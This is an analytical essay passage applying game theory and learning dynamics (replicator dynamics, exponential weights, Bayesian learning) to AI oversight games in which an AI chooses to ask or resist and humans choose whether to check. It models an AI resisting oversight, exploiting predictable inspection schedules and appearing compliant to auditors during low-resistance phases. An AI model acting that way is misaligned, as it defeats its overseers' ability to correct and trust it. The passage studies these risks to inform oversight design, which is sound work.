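Nash's remark about players who gather evidence on their options comes from his second interpretation of equilibrium, which he called *mass action*. He imagined that each role in the game had a large population of players, and that members of these populations met at random. An equilibrium then describes a stable share of each population choosing each action, and no individual has to randomise or even know the whole game. In the inspection example, there might be 900 AI systems and 900 overseers, with 100 systems resisting and 180 overseers checking at any time.

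Nash's account fits the overseers better than the AI because it requires many participants who learn separately. A developer may deploy 900 copies of one model, but an update to the model changes all of them at once, so there may be only one learner on the AI's side.

The most ambitious theory of learning for individual players came from Ehud Kalai and Ehud Lehrer in 1993. Two players repeat a game indefinitely. Each begins with a *prior*, a probability distribution over the strategies the other might follow for the whole repeated game, updates it by Bayes' rule after every round, and always plays a best response to their current beliefs. If each prior contains a *grain of truth*, meaning it gives some positive probability, however small, to the strategy the other player is using, the players learn to predict each other, and their play comes to resemble an equilibrium of the repeated game.

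*A Formal Solution to the Grain of Truth Problem* (Leike, Taylor and Fallenstein, 2016) gives an example where the condition holds. In a repeated prisoner's dilemma, each player expects the other to cooperate until some unknown round, or until somebody defects, and to defect from then on. The best response to any such belief is a strategy of the same kind, so each player's prior includes the other's actual strategy. Depending on their priors, the players either cooperate forever or defect forever from some round on. So even when the condition holds, the theorem guarantees only some equilibrium, not a particular one. In ask/oversee, an AI that always plays and a human who always trusts can predict each other perfectly.

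The example is also fragile. If the players also consider it possible that the other copies their last move, the best response is no longer one of the strategies they consider. Nachbar (1997) showed in *Prediction, Optimization, and Learning in Repeated Games* that this is normal in many repeated games. If players hold beliefs that are diverse in a certain sense and then optimise, each chooses a strategy that the other was certain they would not play.

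The matching-pennies example in Nachbar's 1996 draft can be adapted to the inspection game. Suppose each player thinks the other will do one of three things: always take the first action, always take the second, or randomise every round at the equilibrium rate. Each player can learn to predict any of these. But the best response to such beliefs is to react to what the other does, which is not one of the three. If the AI sees no check in the first round, it can rule out constant checking, so it resists from then on. If the human sees the AI defer in the first round, they can rule out constant resistance, so they stop checking.

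Suppose that in the first round the AI defers and the human does not check, and that the AI resists in every later round. After the second round, the human has seen the AI both defer and resist, so the only remaining hypothesis is that it randomises at 1/9. At that rate, not checking is as good as checking, so the human may go on not checking forever and lose 9 per round, even though both players are Bayesian and optimising. A sensible overseer would become suspicious, meaning that they would consider more than three strategies.

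Nachbar's theorem implies that players can't solve the problem just by considering more strategies. In matching pennies, every strategy without randomisation has an opposing strategy that beats it in every round. A player who finds such a strategy optimal must be almost sure that the opponent will not use the one that beats it. Nachbar calls a set of strategies *neutral* if, among other things, it does not depend on the payoffs, treats the players alike and includes trivial variants of its members. A neutral set that contains a strategy without randomisation therefore also contains one that beats it. Making the set larger only makes the best response more complicated. For matching pennies and several other games, Nachbar proves that no beliefs let both players learn to predict every strategy in a neutral set and also find a best response inside it. He claims only that caution and optimisation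 are not enough to rule out failure, not that learning must fail.

Norman (2022), in *The Possibility of Bayesian Learning in Repeated Games*, replied that players need only be able to learn *optimal* play, not every strategy the other might adopt. With this weaker requirement, Norman finds that rational learning of equilibrium is possible in an important class of games that includes coordination games. That is encouraging for ask/oversee, which is a coordination game, though coordinating on play/trust would also count as successful learning.

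Equilibrium is even harder to justify when the players do not know each other's payoffs. *On the Impossibility of Predicting the Behavior of Rational Agents* (Foster and Young, 2001) takes a game such as matching pennies and adds a small random amount to each payoff, drawn once before play begins and known only to the player who receives it. The players may use any method to forecast from observed play. If the random amounts are small enough, then with probability 1 at least one player never learns to predict the other, and play does not come close to equilibrium.

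The reason is easiest to see for players who care only about the current round, and for them it also applies to the inspection example. Suppose that a check costs the human roughly 1, but the AI does not know the exact figure. The human is willing to randomise only if this cost equals 9 times the probability they give to resistance. After any number of rounds, the human could have made only finitely many forecasts, because there are only finitely many possible histories. The chance that a randomly drawn cost is exactly 9 times one of those forecasts is zero. So the human strictly prefers either to check or not to check, and the same argument applies to the AI. If both forecast well, each knows what the other is about to do. But every pair of definite actions gives one of them a reason to switch, so in nearly every round at least one player's forecast is badly wrong.

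Most of Foster and Young's proof, which covers zero-sum games (where one player's gain is the other's loss), is spent extending this to patient players. They also point out that an outside observer may not notice anything wrong. In matching pennies, if each player responds to the average of the other's past moves, the long-run frequencies of their moves approach the mixed equilibrium, even though neither player ever randomises. So an auditor who finds that an AI resisted in 1/9 of past rounds has not shown that it will resist with probability 1/9 in the next round.

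### Beliefs large enough to contain the truth

Leike and colleagues looked for a set of strategies that contains every computable strategy and also the best responses to beliefs about that set. The obstacle is that the players must predict each other. Binmore (1988) had already studied rational players as computing machines, and *Reflective Oracles* (2015) describes what goes wrong when such machines simulate each other. If two programs each have to simulate the other, neither finishes. And if a program could find out its own output in advance, it could do the opposite, which would be a contradiction.

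They avoid this problem with an imaginary device called a *reflective oracle*. A program can query it about whether another program, which may use the same oracle, will output 1 with probability above p. The oracle answers correctly if the true probability is above or below p, and may answer at random if it is exactly p. Suppose a program uses the oracle to check which of two outputs it is more likely to give, then gives the other. The oracle answers at random with equal odds, so the program gives each output half the time and there is no contradiction.

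Leike and colleagues use such an oracle to obtain a set of strategies that includes best responses to the strategies in it. Kalai and Lehrer's theorem then applies, so Bayesian players who know the game they are repeating approach an approximate equilibrium.

If the players do not know the game, this can fail. Leike and colleagues describe a game of matching pennies in which each player believes that breaking their habit would probably bring zero reward forever. One player always shows heads and wins when the coins differ, while the other repeats heads, heads, tails. The first player wins a third of the rounds and could win two thirds by always showing tails, but never tries it. As a remedy, Leike and colleagues propose *Thompson sampling*, in which a player draws a hypothesis at random from their current beliefs, acts for a while as if it were true, and then draws again. This randomness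 makes the players explore, and the paper proves that players who use the method approach an approximate equilibrium in any computable environment, even an unknown one.

*Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games* (2025) extends this programme with convergence results for Bayesian players in known repeated games and for Thompson sampling in unknown ones. It also uses the same methods to construct an agent with consistent beliefs about its own policy.

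These results answer the objection that no large set of beliefs could contain the truth, but they help much less with an actual overseer and AI. The strategies are *limit computable*, meaning a program can approximate them ever more closely but nobody can tell when the current approximation is good. The theorems concern what happens as time goes to infinity. Players also learn to predict behavior only in situations that actually arise, so an AI that never asks may never learn how the human would have answered. Exploration could teach it this, but an AI that explores widely enough to learn how its overseers react to everything will at some point try resisting them.

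### People and trained systems

Neither justification fits the usual human–AI case well. An AI trained by policy gradient, as in Overman and Bayati's experiments, need not represent the game, the human's payoffs or the human's expectations. It may behave as an equilibrium prescribes, but the explanation would then have to be its training rather than any reasoning about the game. A human overseer with hundreds of decisions to review may act out of habit, without considering how the AI would respond.

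An AI that overestimates how strategically a person is acting can do worse than one that assumes the person isn't acting strategically at all. Milli and Dragan (2019), in *Literal or Pedagogic Human?*, studied this for a robot that learns what a person wants by watching them. A *literal* person just pursues their goal, while a *pedagogic* person chooses actions that will teach the robot what the goal is. The robot is also called literal or pedagogic, according to which kind of person it assumes it is watching.

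In their illustration, a robot wants to find out whether it may walk on the grass. If grass is allowed, a literal person is equally likely to take the grass or the pavement, but a pedagogic person always takes the grass to show that it is allowed. The robot sees somebody use the pavement. If it started out undecided, a literal robot, which assumes the person is literal, lowers the probability that grass is allowed from 1/2 to 1/3. A pedagogic robot, which assumes the person is teaching, concludes that grass is forbidden, because the person would have walked on it if it were allowed. That conclusion is unjustified if the person was not teaching.

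Milli and Dragan prove that such mistakes are worse in one direction. Write U for the payoff that the two share, H₀ and R₀ for the literal human and robot, and H₁ and R₁ for the pedagogic ones. Then

U(H₁, R₁) ≥ U(H₁, R₀) ≥ U(H₀, R₀) ≥ U(H₀, R₁).

The first inequality holds because R₁ is the best response to H₁, and the last because R₀ is the best response to H₀. The middle one requires only that, with a literal robot, the human does at least as well by teaching as by not teaching. So the pedagogic robot is part of both the best combination and the worst, depending on whether the human teaches.

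They then tested the robots on data from an earlier experiment with 60 people recruited online. Participants moved through a grid towards a goal worth 10 points, over tiles of three colours. Each colour was either safe or took away 2 points per tile, so there were eight possible sets of rules. One group earned money only for their own points. The other group knew that a learner would watch their route, and received the learner's points as a bonus. The robots had to infer from the routes which set of rules applied.

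As the theorem predicts, the pedagogic robot did significantly worse with people who were not teaching than the literal robot did with people who were. But even with people who were trying to teach, the pedagogic robot did slightly, though not significantly, worse than the literal robot. It had done better than the literal robot with simulated teachers who behaved exactly as the model assumed.

Part of the explanation is that people differ. The literal model better described 89.7% of the people in the first group, but the pedagogic model better described only 70.0% of those in the second. When Milli and Dragan simulated teachers who followed the pedagogic model 70% of the time, the pedagogic robot's accuracy fell by about ten percentage points to 90%, while the literal robot's hardly changed. The pedagogic robot should still have been more accurate than the literal one, so the real participants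 must have departed from the model in other ways too. Giving the robot a model that predicted people's behaviour more accurately did not help.

This is a small study of teaching, and nobody in it had to correct or stop an AI. The participants also believed that their learner was another person. But the study does test the kind of assumption that an equilibrium claim makes about the human, and it does so in an easy case. The two sides wanted the same thing, the second group had a financial reason to teach, and the pedagogic robot's model of the human included only one extra step of strategic thought, whereas an equilibrium requires such steps to be consistent at every level.

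The argument that players reach equilibrium by reasoning is stronger when the AI can model its overseers. In ask/oversee, an AI that correctly predicts even 5% oversight has reason to ask, without any trial and error. In the inspection example, the same ability can work against the human. If the human checks every fifth round, which matches the equilibrium rate of 1/5, an AI that has worked out the schedule resists in the other four. Uncaught resistance rises from 9% of rounds to 80%, and the human's average loss rises from 1 to 7.4. The human therefore has to make individual checks unpredictable, even if the AI knows how often they happen.

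The case for expecting equilibrium is strongest when rules are announced in advance, because the announcement can give the players the shared knowledge that Aumann and Brandenburger's conditions require. If the human in ask/oversee credibly commits to overseeing at least 2% of steps at random, playing is no longer a best response for the AI to anything the human might do. The AI can rule out playing, and the human, knowing this, can rule out trusting, which leaves only ask/oversee. In the inspection example, a commitment to check a random quarter of rounds makes resisting worth −0.25 to the AI, so it defers. The human loses 0.25 per round on average, compared with 1 in the mixed equilibrium.

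But this outcome is not an equilibrium of the original inspection game. Once the AI always defers, the human could gain 0.25 per round by quietly dropping the checks, and an AI that reasons well will know this. The announcement therefore has to bind the human, for instance through software that selects the rounds and carries out the checks even if the human would rather stop.

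## Checking whether learning converges in the game

When players cannot reason their way to an equilibrium and no announcement binds them to one, the claim that they will play an equilibrium depends on learning. Whether learning converges to one depends on the type of game and the players' learning rule. It also matters whether the last iterate converges or only the time average, since the average can converge while the players' current behaviour keeps changing forever.

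### Potential games

The ask/oversee example is a potential game, and replicator dynamics can't cycle in it. With p the probability that the AI asks and q the probability that the human oversees, the game's potential Φ changes during learning at the rate

dΦ/dt = p(1 − p)(10q − 0.1)² + q(1 − q)(10p − 0.1)².

Neither term can be negative, so play cannot cycle, because a cycle would have to bring Φ back down to an earlier value. From almost every starting point where both players randomise, play ends at either ask/oversee or play/trust, depending on where it began.

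Leonardos and colleagues proved the convergence result described earlier for policy gradient in Markov potential games. They also showed that a designer cannot establish the potential property one state at a time. A Markov game may lack a potential even though the game in every state has one, and a Markov potential game can contain states in which the players' interests are directly opposed. Showing that the AI and the human want the same thing at each step therefore doesn't prove that the whole game has a potential.

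Whether learning converges depends on the learning rule, even in a potential game. Suppose the AI and the human each choose the best response to the other's previous action in every round. If they start with the AI asking and the human trusting, the AI switches to playing and the human to overseeing. In the next round, both switch back. They alternate between these two outcomes forever, losing 10.1 each time, and the human never stops an unsafe proposal. If each player instead reconsiders with probability 1/2 in each round, one of them will eventually switch alone, which takes them to an equilibrium.

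### Dominance-solvable games

An action is *strictly dominated* if another action does better whatever the other player does. A game is *dominance-solvable* if deleting such actions, and then any that become dominated as a result, leaves a single outcome. Learning can carry out the same deletions. Under replicator dynamics, the ratio between the probabilities of two actions a and b changes according to

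d/dt ln(xₐ/x_b) = uₐ − u_b.

If action a always earns at least g less than action b, the ratio of a's probability to b's shrinks at least as fast as e^(−gt). Once a is rare enough, the other player's payoffs are almost what they would be without it, so the next dominated action dies out in the same way. The last iterate therefore converges to the one outcome that remains, provided every action starts with positive probability. The same argument works for exponential weights.

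The human's commitment to oversee at least 2% of steps made the ask/oversee game dominance-solvable. With that commitment, the AI gains at least 10 × 0.02 − 0.1 = 0.1 per step by asking. An AI that initially asks in one of every thousand steps will be asking in more than 1% of steps within about 23 units of time, and from then on the human also gains by overseeing more often. Vanishing external regret alone would not guarantee this, as the example with the wasteful third action showed.

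### The inspection example under replicator dynamics

The inspection example has neither a potential nor a dominated action. With r the probability that the AI resists and c the probability that the human checks, the replicator dynamics were

dr/dt = r(1 − r)(1 − 5c) and dc/dt = c(1 − c)(9r − 1).

Dividing one equation by the other removes time, and the terms in r and c can then be separated:

(−1/r + 8/(1 − r)) dr = (1/c − 4/(1 − c)) dc.

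Integrating both sides gives a quantity that never changes during learning:

H = −ln r − 8 ln(1 − r) − ln c − 4 ln(1 − c).

H is lowest, about 5.64, at the equilibrium r = 1/9, c = 1/5. If both players start at 0.5, H is 14 ln 2, or about 9.70, and stays there. The players therefore move around the equilibrium on a closed loop and can't get close to it.

From the starting point, where the human checks half the time, resistance is a losing choice and becomes rarer. The human checks more often at first, up to about 79% of rounds, and then less and less because there is little resistance left to catch. Once checks fall below 20%, resistance becomes the better choice again and starts to recover, while checks keep falling to about 0.14%. Resistance keeps rising until checks climb back to 20%. Its minimum and maximum therefore both occur at c = 1/5, and substituting that value into H gives about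 0.07% and about 56%.

The averages over each loop still equal the equilibrium values exactly. ln(c/(1 − c)) changes at the rate 9r − 1 and returns to its starting value after each loop, so 9r − 1 must average zero and r must average 1/9. By the same argument, c averages 1/5. The rate of unchecked resistance is r(1 − c), or r − rc, so its average also depends on the average of rc. ln(1 − r) changes at the rate −r + 5rc and also returns to its starting value, so rc averages one fifth of 1/9, which is 1/45. Unchecked resistance therefore averages 1/9 − 1/45 = 4/45, or 8.9%, just as in equilibrium.

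At the worst point in the loop, though, the AI resists unchecked in about 50% of rounds. For roughly 45% of each loop, it resists in fewer than 1% of rounds, so an auditor who arrived then would see an AI that almost always defers.

### Recurrence, outward spirals and optimistic updates

The loop is an instance of a general result about zero-sum games. *Cycles in adversarial regularized learning* (Mertikopoulos, Papadimitriou and Piliouras, 2017) studies players who favour the actions that have earned most so far but are penalised for concentrating on too few of them. One choice of penalty gives replicator dynamics. If a zero-sum game has an equilibrium that uses every action, such learning in continuous time is *Poincaré recurrent*, meaning that from almost every starting point, play returns arbitrarily close to where it started, infinitely often. This remains true if the players use different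 penalties or their payoffs are rescaled.

We can convert the inspection example into a zero-sum game without changing how either player learns, except for how fast the human does. To do this, we multiply the human's payoffs by 5/9, then add 4 to them whenever the AI resists, and add 5/9 to the AI's payoff whenever the human checks. The two players' payoffs then sum to zero in every cell. Each added amount depends only on what the other player does, so it gives neither player a reason to choose differently.

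When two players have two actions each, learning in the long run can reach a fixed point, cycle, or follow a slightly more complicated combination of these. Milionis, Papadimitriou and colleagues (2022) explain in *Nash, Conley, and Computation* why larger games are harder to predict. In two dimensions, learning paths cannot cross, which keeps them orderly, but in three or more they can be chaotic. An AI with several ways of resisting may therefore never settle into a regular schedule that an overseer could recognise.

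Real training proceeds in steps, which makes play spiral outwards. Exponential weights with step size η raises the log-odds of resisting, ln(r/(1 − r)), by η(1 − 5c) and the log-odds of checking by η(9r − 1) in each round. In log-odds coordinates, each loop encloses a convex region and each step follows the tangent to the loop, so the step ends outside the region and H rises. With η = 0.1, a small deviation from the equilibrium doubles in about 195 rounds, a little more than two and a half turns. A smaller step size slows the spiral but doesn't reverse it.

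*Chaos, Extremism and Optimism* (2020) describes earlier proofs that exponential weights moves to the boundary of the strategy space in zero-sum games, where a player almost never takes some actions, even if the equilibrium uses every action. Milionis and colleagues credit Bailey and Piliouras (2018) with showing that strong guarantees about the time average can hold while the play itself diverges. *Stochastic Multiplicative Weights Updates in Zero-Sum Games* (2021) covers a randomised form of the method, in which the expected time for play to return to a closed region inside the boundary is infinite once it leaves.

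A small change to the rule can restore convergence of the last iterate. An *optimistic* learner assumes that the latest change in payoffs will continue, so it updates on twice the latest payoff minus the one before. In the inspection example, an AI that sees checks becoming more common starts reducing its resistance slightly earlier than it would under the ordinary rule. If both players use the optimistic rule with η = 0.1, a small deviation from equilibrium halves about every 193 rounds instead of doubling.

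Daskalakis and Panageas (2018) proved in *Last-Iterate Convergence* that optimistic exponential weights converges in zero-sum games with a single equilibrium if both players start with uniform probabilities and use a suitable step size. *Last-Iterate Convergence of Optimistic Multiplicative Weight Update* (2026) extends this result to a broader class of smooth problems, using a small constant step size.

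However, *From Average-Iterate to Last-Iterate Convergence in Games* (2025) notes that convergence can be arbitrarily slow, so no guaranteed speed holds for all zero-sum games. Convergence is also guaranteed only if the payoffs stay the same. *Last-iterate Convergence Separation between Extra-gradient and Optimism in Constrained Periodic Games* (2024) constructs a zero-sum game in which the payoffs change periodically but the equilibrium does not, and the optimistic rule fails to converge to that equilibrium. An overseer whose workload changes from week to week may face a similar problem.

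A more basic problem is that a developer can choose the AI's learning rule but not the human's. In the inspection example, if only the AI uses the optimistic rule, small deviations from equilibrium grow so slowly that they take about 27,000 rounds to double, so the two players keep circling it.

### What no learning rule can guarantee

Sergiu Hart and Andreu Mas-Colell showed in 2003 that, outside these classes of games, a natural kind of learning rule cannot always reach equilibrium. Their theorem concerns *uncoupled* rules, in which a player's updates may depend on everyone's current behaviour and on that player's own payoffs, but not on the payoffs of others. It states that, for some families of games, no uncoupled rule meets a certain set of conditions, which *Stinespring's Dilation, Universal-NOT, and Limitations of Quantum Uncoupled Learning* (2026) gives. The rule must be continuously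 differentiable, and in every game of the family, the only equilibrium must be a rest point that attracts all paths. Small deviations from that equilibrium must also die out exponentially.

Their proof uses games with three players, but versions of the inspection game with different costs and penalties show how it works. The equilibrium rate of resistance is one ninth of the human's cost of checking, which an uncoupled AI cannot see. When the human checks exactly 1/5 of the time, any rate of resistance could be the equilibrium one, for some cost. The AI's rule must therefore keep the AI's rate unchanged, whatever it is, so it doesn't correct deviations in that rate. For the same reason, the human's rule doesn't correct deviations in the human's rate. Both diagonal entries are then zero in the matrix that describes how small deviations develop, so its eigenvalues sum to zero. Exponential stability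 requires both eigenvalues to have negative real parts, which is impossible if they sum to zero.

The theorem does not apply to optimistic rules, because they use earlier payoffs, or to some randomised rules. *Communication complexity of approximate Nash equilibria* (2016) notes that several uncoupled rules do reach approximate equilibria, though for some games with two actions per player, every such rule needs a number of rounds that grows exponentially with the number of players.

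Milionis and colleagues' theorem also covers players who know each other's payoffs. It applies to any deterministic rule in which the players' next behaviour depends continuously on their current behaviour and on nothing earlier. They use a two-player game with three actions each, a variant of rock-paper-scissors, whose equilibria form a closed six-sided loop. Roughly speaking, a loop has a hole in it and the space of all behaviours has none, so a continuous rule can't draw the whole space onto the loop. So for every such rule, some starting points don't lead to an equilibrium, at least in the strong sense of convergence that the theorem uses. Slight changes to the payoffs give a family of games in which no such rule converges, in the same sense, even to approximate equilibria. With payoffs scaled between 0 and 1, this holds for approximation errors up to about 0.09.

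*On the Complexity of Learning Nash Equilibria* (Biggar, Papadimitriou and Piliouras, 2026) points out that the exact version of this theorem relies on a *degenerate* game, in which a numerical coincidence gives some strategy more best responses than the number of actions it mixes. Almost no games are degenerate, and neither ask/oversee nor the inspection example is. The theorem also uses a stricter standard of convergence than every path ending at an equilibrium. A single measure of progress must fall whenever play is not at an equilibrium, and it must have the same value at all equilibria that are connected to each other.

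Convergent rules exist if these two conditions are dropped. The simplest picks one equilibrium and moves the players straight towards it from wherever they are. Someone who knows both payoff tables in the inspection example could work this out by hand. In large games, however, finding the direction is as hard as finding an equilibrium, and nobody knows an efficient way to do that. Biggar and colleagues describe a second, more complicated family of convergent rules and show that it has a similar problem.

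Biggar and colleagues conjecture that no learning rule with efficiently computable steps converges to equilibrium in every game unless P = PPAD, which would mean that Nash equilibria can be found efficiently in general. The conjecture is hard to prove because it allows the rule to take exponentially many steps, so such a rule would not obviously provide a fast method for anything. They prove a weaker statement about rules that come with an efficiently computable measure of progress. They also show that a common style of proof, which treats the rule as a black box, is unlikely to settle the full conjecture.

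These are worst-case results, and many games are easier. In *Game Connectivity and Adaptive Dynamics*, Johnston, Savery and colleagues (2026) study typical games that have a pure equilibrium. They draw an arrow from one combination of actions to another whenever a single player can reach it by switching to a best response. A game is *connected* if it has a pure equilibrium and the arrows lead from every combination that is not a pure equilibrium to every one that is. Among games that have a pure equilibrium and no ties in the players' preferences, the share that are not connected shrinks exponentially as the number of players grows, provided that players don't have too many actions each.

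In a connected game, a simple uncoupled rule finds a pure equilibrium with probability 1 and stays there. In each round, every player switches to a best response with some fixed probability and otherwise repeats their last action, as in the version of ask/oversee where players reconsider half the time. Hart and Mas-Colell showed in later work that no rule this simple succeeds in *every* game with a pure equilibrium once there are enough players. Johnston and colleagues' result is consistent with this, because they show only that the exceptions are rare.

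This is encouraging for large groups of AI agents and overseers, but less so for one AI and one human. If the number of players is fixed and the number of actions grows, the share of connected games stays below one even in the limit. The results also leave out games without a pure equilibrium, like the inspection example. Such games make up about 37% of large random games. Real oversight games are not drawn at random, and the theorem does not cover how long learning takes. Connectedness can also be bad for safety, because if a connected game has both a safe and an unsafe pure equilibrium, players who start anywhere other than an equilibrium have some chance of ending at either one.

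The table shows what an overseer can expect in each class of game.

| Type of game | Learning rule | What converges | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Markov potential | Independent policy gradient | Last iterate, to an approximate equilibrium | Leonardos and colleagues |
| Dominance-solvable | Replicator dynamics or exponential weights | Last iterate, to the outcome that survives deletion | The argument above |
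| Two-player zero-sum, equilibrium using every action | Replicator dynamics | Time average only; current play keeps returning near its start | Mertikopoulos and colleagues |
| Two-player zero-sum, equilibrium using every action | Exponential weights in small fixed steps | Time average, approximately; current play moves to the boundary | *Chaos, Extremism and Optimism*; Milionis and colleagues |
| Two-player zero-sum, single equilibrium | Optimistic exponential weights, used by both players | Last iterate | Daskalakis and Panageas |
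| General | Smooth uncoupled rules without memory | Neither guaranteed to reach Nash equilibrium in every game | Hart and Mas-Colell |
| Most games with a pure equilibrium and many players | Best response with occasional repetition | Last iterate, to a pure equilibrium | Johnston and colleagues |

No-regret rules have a time-average guarantee in all of these games, but in general it leads only to the set of coarse correlated equilibria.

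### Language models trained by self-play

Developers already train language models in a kind of game where cycling is a known problem. The usual way of training a model on human preferences gives each response a single score, so it can't represent a cycle in which people prefer A to B, B to C and C to A. Nash learning from human feedback instead treats training as a zero-sum game between two language models. Each model proposes a response, and its payoff is the probability that people prefer its response to the other's. At equilibrium, people prefer each model's responses to those of any other model at least half the time.

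Liu, Oikonomou and colleagues (2024), in *COMAL*, used three possible responses to demonstrate the problem. People prefer b to a with probability 0.9, c to b with probability 0.9, and a to c with probability 0.8. The only equilibrium gives a, b and c with probabilities 4/11, 3/11 and 4/11. Three of the existing training methods they tried cycled. Iterated direct preference optimisation, a widely used method, jumped between models that each gave a single response almost always, because people prefer some other response to each one. A fourth method, which penalises moving away from a reference model, settled away from the equilibrium and so lost the guarantee of winning half the time.

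Such a game cycles more strongly when a ranking explains less of the preferences. In *Transitivity Meets Cyclicity*, Huang, Li and colleagues (2026) split the log-odds of preferring one response to another into a difference between two scores and a purely cyclic remainder. In the example above, averaging each response's log-odds against all three gives scores of about −0.27 for a, 0 for b and 0.27 for c. The remainder is a cycle of strength 1.93 in each comparison, so the ranking explains very little. Huang and colleagues propose training on the ranking first and gradually adding the cyclic part to make convergence more reliable.

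*How Sampling Shapes LLM Alignment* (2026) provides the most direct recent evidence about human preferences. It simulated repeated training on preference tables built from real human feedback. The simulated models oscillated on a broad range of tables with cyclic preferences, and the oscillations were stronger on average when training reinforced the models' own earlier outputs more. Some cyclic tables may not produce oscillations, and a simulation with a short list of responses leaves out much of what happens in a neural network.

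The evidence from trained language models is less direct. Liu and colleagues trained a model with 1.5 billion parameters for up to 42 iterations. One of the methods that had cycled in the small game improved quickly at first, then fell behind the others as its answers rapidly grew longer. They took this as a sign of instability, but it doesn't show that the model was cycling. *R-Diverse* (2026) reports cycling in a different kind of self-play, where one model writes questions for another to solve. The question writer went back to earlier types of question because its training rewarded variety only within the current batch.

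Some learning methods converge in the last iterate. Zhou, Fazel and Du (2025), in *Extragradient Preference Optimization (EGPO)*, prove that their method converges quickly in the game with a penalty for moving away from a reference model, and more slowly in the original game. *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback* (2026), an overview of the mathematics, notes that such methods need careful, conservative updates. In these games the developer controls both players and can give both a learning rule that converges, which is not possible when one player is a human overseer.

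Other methods guarantee only that their iterates converge to equilibrium on average. *Aligning Language Models with General Preferences* (2026) describes one such method, Direct Nash Optimization. The method's best-known benchmark result came from a separate, practical variant. The average is a mixture of all the models saved during training. To use it, a developer would have to keep every saved model and pick one at random to answer each request. *Unregularized Linear Convergence in Zero-Sum Game from Preference Feedback* (2025) describes the storage and computation required as enormous. Liu and colleagues knew of nobody who had done this.

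Developers normally deploy a single saved model, often the last, and a guarantee about the average over training does not cover it. In the game with three responses, a model that always gives response a loses 90% of comparisons with one that always gives b, although the average over its training may be close to equilibrium. In the inspection example, if training stops when the AI resists 56% of the time and the human then checks a random fifth of rounds, the AI resists unchecked in 45% of rounds, about five times the average over the loop. If training stops when resistance is at its lowest, the AI resists unchecked in fewer than 0.1% of rounds.

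## Finding which equilibrium learning reaches

Even when learning converges, it can reach the wrong equilibrium. In the ask/oversee example, it can end at play/trust, so a claim that the AI will learn to defer also needs an argument about where learning starts.

### Which equilibria attract learners

An equilibrium is *stable* if play that starts close enough to it stays close. It is *attracting* if play that starts close enough converges to it, and *asymptotically stable* if it is both. Its *basin of attraction* is the set of all starting points from which learning converges to it. Asymptotic stability guarantees only that the basin includes some neighbourhood of the equilibrium, which may be too small for any real training run to start in.

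*No-regret learning and mixed Nash equilibria* (Flokas, Vlatakis-Gkaragkounis and colleagues, 2020) proves that only strict equilibria can be asymptotically stable under *follow the regularized leader*, the family of rules from the previous section that includes replicator dynamics and exponential weights.

The inspection example shows why a mixed equilibrium fails. In log-odds, with ℓ = ln(r/(1 − r)) for resisting and m = ln(c/(1 − c)) for checking, replicator dynamics becomes

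dℓ/dt = 1 − 5c and dm/dt = 9r − 1.

The AI's and the human's log-odds each change at a rate that depends only on the other's behaviour. Because neither player's log-odds affect their own rate of change, learning can move and distort a small patch of starting points around a mixed equilibrium, but it can't change the patch's area. The equilibrium therefore can't attract every nearby point, since that would shrink the patch to nothing. This argument doesn't rule out convergence to a pure equilibrium, which is infinitely far away in log-odds, so play can approach it forever without the patch losing area.

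Other researchers had shown that strict equilibria are asymptotically stable under these rules. In the ask/oversee game, the ask/oversee and play/trust equilibria therefore both attract nearby learners, but the mixed equilibrium at 1% does not.

Flokas and colleagues assume continuous time and players who see exact payoffs. Giannou, Vlatakis-Gkaragkounis and Mertikopoulos (2021), in *Survival of the strictest*, reach the same conclusion for players who learn in discrete steps from noisy information, including players who see only the payoff of the action they took. Play converges to a strict equilibrium with any desired probability below 1, provided it starts close enough. Convergence cannot be certain because a single unlucky estimate can push play away permanently.

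The positive half of this result requires conditions that many training runs do not meet. The step size must shrink over time. Players who see only their own payoffs must also keep trying actions at random, with a probability that falls to zero at a suitable rate. The theorem does not cover a run with a fixed learning rate and 10% exploration throughout, or the optimistic rules from the previous section, which can converge to a mixed equilibrium.

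Learners may be drawn to a set of actions even when no single equilibrium attracts them. A set of actions for each player is *closed under better replies* if, when everyone is choosing from it, any player who switches to an action outside it does worse. *The equivalence of dynamic and strategic stability under regularized learning in games* shows that learners are drawn to such a set and stay near it, and that no other set of actions for each player has both properties. Suppose the AI in the inspection example could also resist so crudely that it always loses 10. The AI would learn to drop that action, and play would keep cycling through the original four outcomes. In the original game, the only closed set is the whole game, because in every cell one player gains by switching. But if a game has a closed set in which every combination of actions is safe, learners who start near it end up behaving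 safely even if they never settle.

### The border in the ask/oversee example

Both strict equilibria are stable, so stability can't tell us which one learning will reach. For that we need the border between their basins. Dividing the two replicator equations for ask/oversee gives

(−0.1/p + 9.9/(1 − p)) dp = (−0.1/q + 9.9/(1 − q)) dq,

where p is the probability that the AI asks and q the probability that the human oversees. It follows that F(p) − F(q) never changes during learning, where

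F(z) = −0.1 ln z − 9.9 ln(1 − z).

The border passes through the mixed equilibrium, where p and q are both 1%, so F(p) = F(q) everywhere on it. The equation also holds whenever p and q are equal, but play then moves directly away from the mixed equilibrium. The solutions with different p and q form the border. F(z) falls until z reaches 1% and rises afterwards, so each starting rate below 1% is paired with exactly one rate above 1%.

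If the AI starts by asking once in 1,000 times, F(p) is about 0.70 and the partner is 3.7%. The players end at ask/oversee if the human starts by overseeing more than 3.7% of the time, and at play/trust if the human starts by overseeing less than that. The game is symmetric, so the same numbers apply with the roles exchanged.

If we drew both starting probabilities at random between 0 and 1, only about one start in 3,000 would fall in the unsafe basin and lead to play/trust. But trained policies do not start at random. A developer may begin with a model that has learned to finish tasks without interrupting anyone, and its overseers may rarely check its work. Both starting probabilities could then be far below 1%.

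The learning rule moves the border too. Policy gradient multiplies the AI's speed by 2p(1 − p) and the human's by 2q(1 − q), if the human also learns this way. The same calculation then works with a different function,

G(z) = 9.8 ln(z/(1 − z)) + 9.9/(1 − z) + 0.1/z.

The table compares the two rules, assuming that both players learn with equal step sizes and exact knowledge of the payoffs.

| AI starts by asking | Human must start above, under replicator dynamics | Human must start above, under policy gradient |
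|---|---|---|
| 1 time in 100 | 1% | 1% |
| 1 time in 1,000 | 3.7% | 70% |
| 1 time in 10,000 | 6.3% | 98.9% |
| 1 time in 1,000,000 | 11% | 99.99% |

Under policy gradient, an AI that almost never asks is very slow to learn that asking earns more reward. Meanwhile, the human finds almost nothing to correct and stops overseeing before the AI has changed. Even so, only about 0.3% of random starting points lead to the unsafe equilibrium, so a developer whose model starts near one edge of the range would miss the problem by relying on an average over random starts.

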